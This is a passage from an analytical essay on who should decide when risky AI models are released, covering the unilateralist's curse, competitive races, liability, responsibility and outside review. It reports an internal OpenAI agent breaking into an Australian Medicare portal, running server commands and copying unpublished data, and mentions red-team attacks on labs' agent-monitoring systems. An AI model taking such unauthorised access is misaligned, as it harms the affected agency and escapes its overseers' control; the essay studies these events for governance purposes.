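In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides based on its own estimate of the action's net benefit. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The party with the highest estimate goes ahead while those with low estimates do nothing, so the action happens more often than it should, even if everyone means well.

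One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

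### The most optimistic estimate

Suppose that N developers could each release a technology whose true value to society, counting benefits and harms, is V. None of them knows V. Each makes an estimate that is off by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low, and releases the technology if the estimate is above zero. Now suppose that V is negative, so nobody should release it, and let p be the chance that one developer's error makes it look worthwhile. If the errors are independent, all N developers judge correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them releases the technology is therefore

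P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five developers each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, P is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. To bring P down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. No developer in the model is selfish or overconfident. If developers also lean towards approving their own products, p is higher.

The size of p depends on how harmful the technology is compared with the errors people make in judging it. Bostrom and colleagues set the typical error (one standard deviation) at 1. If V is −1, each developer has about a 16% chance of approving the technology, and at least one of five developers will release it 58% of the time. If V is −2, the figures are about 2% and 11%. Very harmful technologies are therefore easier to recognise if people's errors stay the same size, but errors about rare catastrophes are probably larger. Armstrong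 (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that when there is little past data, people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. AI companies release different products, so this assumption fits best when the question is whether to make some capability, such as expert hacking, available at all. The curse is milder when an action is reversible, though harm may still occur before anyone notices the mistake. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published for anyone to download.

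### Majorities and vetoes

If the five developers voted and kept to the result, the harmful technology would get out only if at least three of them made the mistake at once. The probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%.

Requiring all five developers to agree would make the release of a harmful technology even rarer, but it would also make a good technology easier to block. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good technology, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. They cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest errors.

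| Who decides | Harmful technology released | Good technology blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently. But AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that several of them had all wrongly assumed that the models in their hacking tests could not reach the internet.

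If all five developers always erred together, a harmful technology would get out 10% of the time under every rule in the table, and a vote would be no better than asking one of them. In practice, their errors are probably only partly shared. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in everyone's tests makes a harmful model look safe to all five, and that otherwise each errs independently, with a total error rate of 10% per developer. If any of them can release the model, it gets out about 28% of the time, compared with 41% if all errors were independent, so the curse is less severe. Under majority rule, however, it gets out about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%, a more than fivefold increase.

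A reader's comment under the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case in which 90% of a population take their opinion from the same guru, so a majority vote counts the guru's opinion many times. The commenter concludes that people should form their views separately and then act together.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who can act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways of following it.

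The developers can deliberate together, sharing their data and reasoning before any of them decides whether to release. This corrects mistakes a developer makes because it lacks a fact that another has. But deliberation takes time, and developers may not know who else is working on the same thing. The information can also be dangerous. An AI company that shows its rivals exactly how its model breaks into a browser has given away part of what it wanted to contain. And people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

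A developer can also defer by treating other people's doubts as evidence and lowering its own estimate of the value of releasing. It can do this without even hearing from them. The winner of an auction is often whoever overestimated the value most, so a sensible bidder offers less than his estimate. Similarly, a developer can reason that its choice makes a difference only if everybody else has declined to release, and lower its estimate for that reason.

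Suppose one of five developers starts out thinking that a technology is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each of the five is right 90% of the time. Its own favourable test raises the chance that the technology is good to 90%. If the other four have each independently judged the technology harmful, that chance drops to 1 in 730.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that if all the developers hold back for this reason, their inaction no longer shows that they think the technology harmful, so each again has only its own opinion to go on. One mathematical solution is for every developer that favours release to go ahead with some fixed probability. With 15 developers who are each right 75% of the time, and who think a wrong release is as bad as a wrong refusal, that probability is about 15%. They would then release a harmful technology about 43% of the time, compared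 with 99% if each followed its own judgement and less than 2% under majority rule. The essay cites evidence that companies bidding in federal auctions correct for overestimates, so developers might make a similar correction. But 43% is still a poor result, and companies are unlikely to decide launches at random.

Finally, a developer can keep its opinion and defer only on the decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would avoid the curse, because the choice would no longer fall to whoever was most optimistic. Voting or following existing laws and customs is more sensible. American microbiologists deferred in this way when they kept to the pause on recombinant DNA experiments until the Asilomar meeting. National laws work less well when several countries can act, because the country most optimistic about a technology may permit what the others forbid.

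A vote also requires deciding who can vote. If only companies able to build a frontier model take part, the vote is biased towards release because it leaves out anyone who never tried to build the technology because they thought it too dangerous. It also leaves out the people who might get hurt. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them, and they doubt whether a party that intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote.

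### Mavericks and safeguards

Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society often has the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for development, because many later stages check for such dangers. If later checks caught 95% of harmful technologies, the 41% in the example would fall to about 2%. A market economy also needs entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless.

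Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. One of his examples is leaded petrol, which came into use in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to control pollution. In 2016 he said future AI would combine all three. His objection therefore gives AI companies little reason for reassurance, because they release frontier models to the public directly after their own review.

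*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more critical of the principle of conformity. It argues that group loyalty and punishment for dissent already discourage people from acting alone, and that adding a general rule against it would slow progress. It praises people who acted alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. In dangerous fields such as weapons, it favors arguments about specific harms over a general suspicion of acting alone.

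That preference is sensible where people know what the harms are. The examples are a less convincing guide to releasing technology. Hospitals could have given up handwashing if it had failed. Many of Tubman's opponents profited from slavery, whereas the curse concerns people who all want the common good but disagree about how to achieve it. Another comment under the essay makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Most of those who kept them secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

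Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit it is not at all clear that more conformity would have made history go better, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas found it "embarrassing" that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest. The mavericks may also have been lucky. Thousands of separate gambles on science may have amounted to one large bet that new knowledge does more good than harm, and that bet succeeded. Or the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. If luck is the explanation, people should conform more from now on. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference that still exists, removing only the curse could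 make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that little of this deference survives in science, where people win prizes for being original and first. There seems to be little of it among AI companies either.

The 2013 version also warns that conformity can help people who are already powerful. A cartel of mafia bosses is less dangerous if each boss leaves whenever he likes. AI companies that agree to hold back dangerous models could similarly use the agreement to protect their profits as well as the public.

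### Releasing despite doubts

In the unilateralist's curse, the developer that releases a harmful technology believes the technology is good. In a commercial race, a developer may think release is a mistake but go ahead because otherwise a rival will take its customers.

Suppose two companies agree completely about the risks. If both wait, each gains 3. If one releases alone, it gains 4 and the other loses 2. If both release, the damage cancels out their sales and each gains nothing. A company does better by releasing whether its rival waits (4 rather than 3) or releases (0 rather than −2). So both release, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. Discussing the risks can't help them, because they already agree. Each needs some assurance that the other will wait too.

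The two problems can also make each other worse. The most optimistic company may release first because it sees no danger, and its more worried rivals may follow to avoid falling behind. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly argues that fierce competition adds to the danger of letting each company decide which risks are acceptable.

Competitors don't always have to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When the two are nearly level, and the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs what they expect to gain from racing, both do best by pausing. The model uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, a very uncertain figure. A company bears a smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe than a whole country does, so by the same reasoning it has less incentive to pause.

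Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. According to Playtech's *Sam Altman avertizează că AI-ul evoluează prea repede și cere limite*, Amodei acknowledged that this was considerably shorter than the 60 days he had argued for. The difference shows how competition affects even a company that wants to slow down. A company can reasonably ask more of everyone than it will do alone, but its voluntary measures may fall short of what it considers prudent.

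Anthropic hopes to improve the industry by example, a strategy it calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to set that example, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

### OpenAI's call for shared limits

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness and that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more emphasis on the drawbacks of acting alone.

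*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

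This mainly remedies the race. In the example of the two companies, a limit that bound both would prevent either from releasing alone, and each would rather both wait than both release.

Developers need a shared measure to apply a shared limit, and OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own scores eight days earlier, even though they show competitors how the company compares.

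Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he also listed weaknesses in the measure. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its model became much more dangerous.

The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen if one did not (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman himself called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Checking matters because each company still gains most if it secretly breaks the agreement while the others keep it. Amodei's proposals, published the same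 day, would rely on law instead of an agreement between companies.

Even if nobody cheats, shared limits don't remove the unilateralist's curse as long as each company judges its own safeguards. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. Suppose five companies reach the same threshold with inadequate safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own are sufficient. There is a 41% chance that at least one will go past the threshold, believing it has kept the agreement, and the others will then be under pressure to follow.

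## Who answers for the decision, and who should make it

If a company goes past an agreed limit because it misjudged its own safeguards, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a sea captain who is responsible for his passengers' safety, but gets drunk and is responsible for the loss of his ship. The captain insists that a storm was responsible, but a court holds him responsible for the deaths.

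### Five senses of responsibility

The table separates five meanings of the word, using the example of criminals who attack a hospital with the help of an AI model.

| Sense | Question | Possible answers in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose actions contributed to it? | The criminals and the company that released the model |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Whose job was it to stop this? | The company and the hospital's computer staff |
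| Being answerable | Who has to explain and justify what happened? | The company's chief executive, the health minister |
| Being to blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | The criminals, and the company if it ignored clear warnings |
| Being liable | Who has to pay or face punishment? | Whoever the law names |

The duty to answer for a decision, the blame for it and the duty to pay for any harm often fall on different people. A minister may have to answer in parliament for a mistake by an official she has never met, although nobody blames her for it. An insurer pays for a fire it did not cause. A chief executive who "takes full responsibility" for an accident may be offering only to answer questions about it.

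A duty to prevent harm exists before anything goes wrong, so a company can breach it without hurting anyone, like Hansson's engineer whose weak bridge happened to hold. The other four kinds of responsibility usually come up only after something has gone wrong, when the company may claim it did not know about the danger.

### When ignorance is an excuse

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor does not know about this danger, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. His ignorance would excuse him if nobody had yet discovered the danger, but he could easily have learned of it, so the ignorance seems to be his own fault. Smith calls his failure to keep up with the journals a benighting act, meaning one that leaves a person ignorant when he later does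 harm.

The doctor is to blame for neglecting his reading, but it is less clear whether he is also to blame for the injury, since he was trying to help when he treated the baby. Another doctor may neglect the same journals and never treat such a baby. If only the first doctor is to blame for an injury, blame depends partly on luck. If both are to blame only for the neglected reading, then a careless developer whose product kills hundreds of people is no more to blame than one whose product happens to work. The law can avoid some of this difficulty by making people pay according to the harm they cause, even if they deserve equal blame.

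In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Gideon Rosen (2004) argues for a stricter standard, under which ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. By that standard, a developer who sincerely thought more safety tests were pointless might escape blame altogether. William FitzPatrick (2008) replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that people can also be blamed for ignorance that comes from their own arrogance or refusal to listen, if it was reasonable to expect better of them. FitzPatrick's view suits release decisions better, because under Rosen's the most overconfident developers would be the hardest to blame.

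How hard a company can reasonably be expected to look for a danger depends on how bad the danger could be, how much it would cost to find out, and whether anyone had warned of it. A company that could kill thousands of people has to look much harder than one that makes kitchen chairs.

### The problem of many hands

In a large organisation, everyone may have a fairly good excuse. The engineer passed on her doubts, her manager thought the reviewers would deal with them, and the reviewers never saw them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was dissatisfied with two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top can be unfair if that person could not have known, and blaming everyone equally ignores that some people did much more than others. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what he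 or she contributed and knew.

Sometimes no individual is to blame for a serious harm. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, describe this as a gap in which the organisation as a whole is responsible but none of its members is. An individual is to blame only if they were able to act responsibly, contributed to the harm, knew or were in a position to know about it, acted freely and did something wrong. In a big enough group, each member may fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

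British prosecutors faced this problem in court after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. It had left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to his post on the bridge, and the captain assumed they were shut. Managers ashore had dismissed requests for a warning light. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed because the law then required prosecutors to prove that a senior person was individually guilty. In 2007 Parliament changed the law so that courts could consider how a company's senior managers had organised its work.

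### The Titan submersible

There was less doubt about who made the decisions at OceanGate, the American company that built the submersible Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. Coast Guard investigators concluded that Rush had "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering decisions, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*.

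Builders of deep-sea submersibles commonly hire a classification society, an independent organisation that checks whether a vessel's design and construction meet technical standards. OceanGate declined, arguing in a 2019 blog post that this process was too slow for new designs and did little to prevent operators' mistakes, which cause most accidents at sea. Both points had some merit, but neither was evidence that OceanGate's hull, made of carbon fibre glued to titanium ends, was strong enough. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate never had anyone work out how many dives the hull could survive.

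The company relied instead on sensors that recorded sounds and strain in the hull during dives. The system produced useful warnings on the 2022 expedition, but OceanGate did not act on them, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The company then left the vessel exposed to the weather between seasons and took it back to the *Titanic* the next year. The NTSB (2025), the US government's transport accident investigator, also found that OceanGate had analysed the sensor data wrongly.

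Rush probably believed Titan would hold, since he was inside it. But his ignorance looks like the kind Smith described. He had turned down an independent review, and people had warned him repeatedly about the danger, as Deliso (2025) reported in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. OceanGate also fired senior staff, and the U.S. Coast Guard found that the threat of dismissal discouraged others from raising safety concerns. A leader who punishes people for raising concerns can't use their silence as an excuse. Rosen's test might still clear Rush if he sincerely thought his critics were wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the test.

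Government agencies also failed in their duties. In 2018 a former employee complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency for workplace safety. The agency did not investigate in time or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard, which thinks early action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its *Titanic* trips. The NTSB also concluded, in a passage quoted by The Maritime Executive, that existing regulations and voluntary guidance had "enabled" the unsafe operation. The agencies have to answer for these failures, but they deserve much less blame than the company, which deliberately exploited confusion about which rules applied.

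The passengers had agreed to go, but their consent does little to justify the risk OceanGate imposed on them, because it relied on a false description. Rush had presented the vessel as indestructible on the basis of safety margins that nobody had confirmed.

Liability also came too late to do much good. Rush was dead, and OceanGate had stopped operating. One victim's family sued for more than $50 million, while the NTSB reported that the submersible and its launch equipment were valued at about $4.2 million.

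### An AI agent and the Medicare portal

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the harm was far smaller and blame was much harder to assign. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

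The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It also copied unpublished statistics. These were totals and contained no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
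|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

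OpenAI can plead ignorance only for the first 54 days, and it could probably have found out sooner. It had given an agent with fewer safeguards access to the internet without monitoring it closely enough to notice what it did. The company has since introduced live monitoring, which sets off an alarm if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this had let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. The quick response suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI could have had such monitoring in June, though it did not yet have the Hugging Face attack of July as a warning.

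For the next 29 days, OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach but did not tell the victim, and ignorance cannot explain that delay. The company then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia was responsible for the flaw in the portal and for how slowly its staff passed the message up. But the flaw does not excuse the breach, and OpenAI could have used a faster route to report it.

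Many people contributed to the breach. Some people at OpenAI gave the agent its task, and others may have decided on its safeguards, its internet access or when to tell Australia. The published documents do not identify anyone who intended a break-in. The Australian government called the agent "rogue", which describes the immediate cause. But the label should not distract from the people who chose to run the agent, because fines and shame cannot make software more careful.

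At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response had not been good enough. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*). OpenAI answered for the breach, at least in part, but has faced no criminal case. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

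The government had asked a rapid review to assess whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the full report. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But their text only advises the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) pointed out.

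The review also suggested a new offence called "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to find one guilty employee, so the offence would deal with much of the problem of many hands. Since 2011, Britain has used a similar offence against companies whose staff pay bribes. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The hard part would be deciding which steps were reasonable. If courts looked only at what other AI companies do, the industry would still be setting its own standard.

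A parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. One would stop regulators from penalising a company based on information it had to report, although they could still investigate independently, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary dated 2 December by the law firm Piper Alderman. This could make companies report sooner, but a regulator that could not find its own evidence might have to let a serious failure go unpunished. None of the recommendations changes the law by itself. The government plans to introduce its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

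### Whether approval shifts responsibility

If a regulator had approved the agent or the submersible beforehand, the regulator would have had to answer for its approval, but this would not have excused the developer. The developer would still have made the product and had a duty to look for dangers the regulator had missed. Its excuse of ignorance would be stronger if it had shown the regulator everything it knew, but worthless if it had hidden something.

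Liability depends on what lawmakers have decided, as two US Supreme Court cases about medical devices show. In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery to a higher pressure than its label allowed. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. The manufacturer, Medtronic, had put the catheter through premarket approval, the FDA's full review for high-risk devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court ruled 8–1 that a federal law barred Riegel from suing under state law over the device's design and labelling. Patients could still sue a manufacturer that had broken the FDA's requirements.

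Lora Lohr also needed emergency surgery, after her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. Before Medtronic sold the pacemaker, the FDA had checked mainly that it was substantially equivalent to older devices. This lighter review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for the full one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let Lohr's claims proceed. The FDA had not decided that the design was safe, so a jury that found it unsafe would not be overruling the agency.

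Justice Antonin Scalia made a reasonable argument for the shield in *Riegel*. He wrote that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, so it may demand a design that would be worse for patients overall. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, replied that Congress passed the law in 1976 to protect patients after a contraceptive device injured many women. She found no sign that Congress had wanted to take away patients' right to compensation.

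A patient who cannot sue the manufacturer usually cannot sue the FDA either, because US law mostly protects the government from claims over judgements such as approving a device. The patient therefore bears the cost of the injury. Because the manufacturer is shielded from these claims, it has less financial reason to keep improving a device once the FDA has approved it.

A legislature that requires approval for a technology can decide whether the developer remains liable afterwards. The federal law on medical devices limits what states can require, but the law on medicines has no equivalent clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug and its label.

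### When the developer cannot pay

Perhaps developers could release whatever they liked if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. A company that expected to pay would take precautions without a regulator telling it which ones to take. This works well for many ordinary products, and the company often knows better than anyone which precautions are worth the money.

Liability fails when the harm is larger than the company's wealth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $0.3 billion would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution lowers the expected harm from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, which is worth more to society than it costs. But the company can never pay more than $10 billion, so its expected payment falls only from $0.1 billion to $0.05 billion. It saves money by skipping the precaution, even if it knows every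 figure and expects the courts to work perfectly.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the company stood to lose at least $60 billion, since 0.5% of $60 billion is $0.3 billion. The largest AI companies are worth much more than that, so the example fits smaller developers better. But much of an AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out that value just as the victims began to sue.

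Compulsory insurance could help. A fair premium for covering the whole $100 billion would be $1 billion without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it, so the company would save $0.5 billion by spending $0.3 billion. The insurer would need to check that the company had taken the precaution, and somebody would have to be willing to insure such a large sum. An insurer that checks safety before offering cover acts somewhat like a regulator, though it answers to its shareholders.

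In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) gives two main reasons for regulating in advance. Those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it, and victims may never sue, for example because they cannot tell who harmed them. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used. Suppose the company could pay the full $100 billion, but courts could trace the harm to it only one time in five. The precaution would then save the company $0.1 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs.

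Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award extra damages when a small accident showed that a company had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. The Medicare breach might be such a case, since its effects were minor but similar behaviour elsewhere could do serious damage. Courts would find it difficult to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, but the company would at least have to pay while it still had money.

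Even a perfect liability system would not have helped much with Titan. Rush was on board, so he already bore as much of the harm as anyone. If the risk of death did not make him reconsider, the threat of a lawsuit would hardly have done so. Liability only deters developers who believe that something might go wrong.

### Comparing the candidates

If liability is not enough, it matters who makes the decision. A good decision-maker would know a lot, have nothing to gain from either answer, and have standing (a right to decide for other people), but no candidate is strong on all three.

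| Candidate | Knowledge | Freedom from interest | Standing to decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Strong on the product, weaker on its social effects | Low, since the developer employs them | None by virtue of their skills |
| Executives | Broad but second-hand | Low | Over the company only |
| Boards | Limited, mostly from executives | Somewhat higher | Over the company only |
| Regulators | Depends on their staff and access | Fairly high, though they fear blame | Given by law |
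| Elected bodies | Weak on the product, better on what the public wants | Mixed | Strongest, but only at home |
| People affected | Strong on their own lives | They may get the harm without the benefit | Each for himself or herself |

Engineers are closest to the evidence, and at Morton Thiokol they were right about the O-rings when their managers were wrong. But their training does not teach them how much risk a hospital patient should bear, and an engineer who objects can lose her job. Letting engineers delay a release would make more sense than letting them approve it. An engineer needs only good evidence of a danger to justify a delay, whereas approval also requires judging whether the benefits are worth the risk.

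Executives can weigh safety, money and timing together and act within hours. Everyone also knows whom to hold accountable afterwards, which reduces the problem of many hands. But executives gain the most from release. Rush had the authority to stop Titan but overruled the people who wanted to. Even well-intentioned executives have no authority over people outside the company.

A board can dismiss an executive like that and hire its own experts, and its members are usually less involved in the daily work. But directors normally owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and they get most of their information from the executives they supervise. OceanGate had a board too. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee are attempts to make boards more independent, but neither represents the public.

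Regulators have no product to sell, can compare several developers and get their authority from law. But they can be slow or too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a dangerous product they approved than for a useful one they delayed. They also need people who understand the technology. Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan. The missed complaint about OceanGate shows that a regulator with the right powers may still fail to use them.

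Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much risk a society should accept, because voters can remove them. But politicians have little time to study an AI model, and they have interests of their own. Australia's government, for example, wants to regulate AI companies but also to have them train their models in the country. National parliaments also answer only to their own voters, while the companies they regulate can affect people elsewhere. When a US company's agent got into an Australian website, no Australian had voted for the US lawmakers who regulate that company.

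The people affected have the strongest moral claim to make the decision, since they will suffer if it is wrong. They also know things that nobody else does, as the Cumbrian farmers did. But they cannot each have a veto, just as people cannot each veto their neighbours' driving. Those who would benefit little are not neutral either. A smaller group can speak for the people affected, as the residents' board did in Cambridge, Massachusetts, though somebody has to choose its members.

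The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that in the United States "nobody else has a veto" over what AI companies release. The group wanted binding regulation, but its complaint does not show that a regulator should do everything.

In November 2026, a committee of British MPs proposed that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Each would do the part it has the knowledge or standing to do. The developer's engineers would still do much of the testing.

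The drawback is that more people share responsibility. After an accident, the developer could point to the regulator's approval, the regulator to the developer's evidence, and the minister to expert advice. A law can make it harder to shift blame this way by naming in advance one person who must sign for each task and explain the decision in public if it turns out badly.

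## Outside checks that cannot forbid a release

Most of the outsiders who examine frontier AI models today cannot stop a release, but they can find errors the company missed, give the public some reason to believe claims it cannot test for itself, and make warnings harder for the company to ignore.

### What a report can do

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result, according to METR's *Updates*. Both companies had good reason to find these weaknesses first. It seems to help when someone's only job is to break the system, as it did at NASA, where Feynman admired the hostile software testers.

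OpenAI expects outsiders to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They may instead find that the evidence is missing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence for reasons including the sample size and the framing of the questions. The conclusion could still have been true, but readers now knew how little the survey supported it.

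METR's review came out in May, about three months after Anthropic had made its decision. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A review this late can improve the next assessment, but not the decision it examines.

A published warning also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance later. Courts, customers and its own staff are likely to blame it more if the danger turns out to be real. The developer in the earlier example bore 5% of the harm and gained by releasing at any risk below 9.2%. If a warning on the public record raises its share of the harm to 20% and the other figures stay the same, that limit becomes

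0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 × 99) ≈ 2.5%.

This is still above society's limit of 1%. But a developer that estimates the risk at 5% would now hold the product back, even though nobody could force it to. The warning doesn't have this effect if the company can block its publication.

### The terms on which an assessor works

An assessor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss it, and on what it may see and publish. A company that picks its own assessor can look for an agreeable one, as food makers could when they chose their safety panels. If the company also pays the assessor, the assessor may lose its next contract by writing a harsh report.

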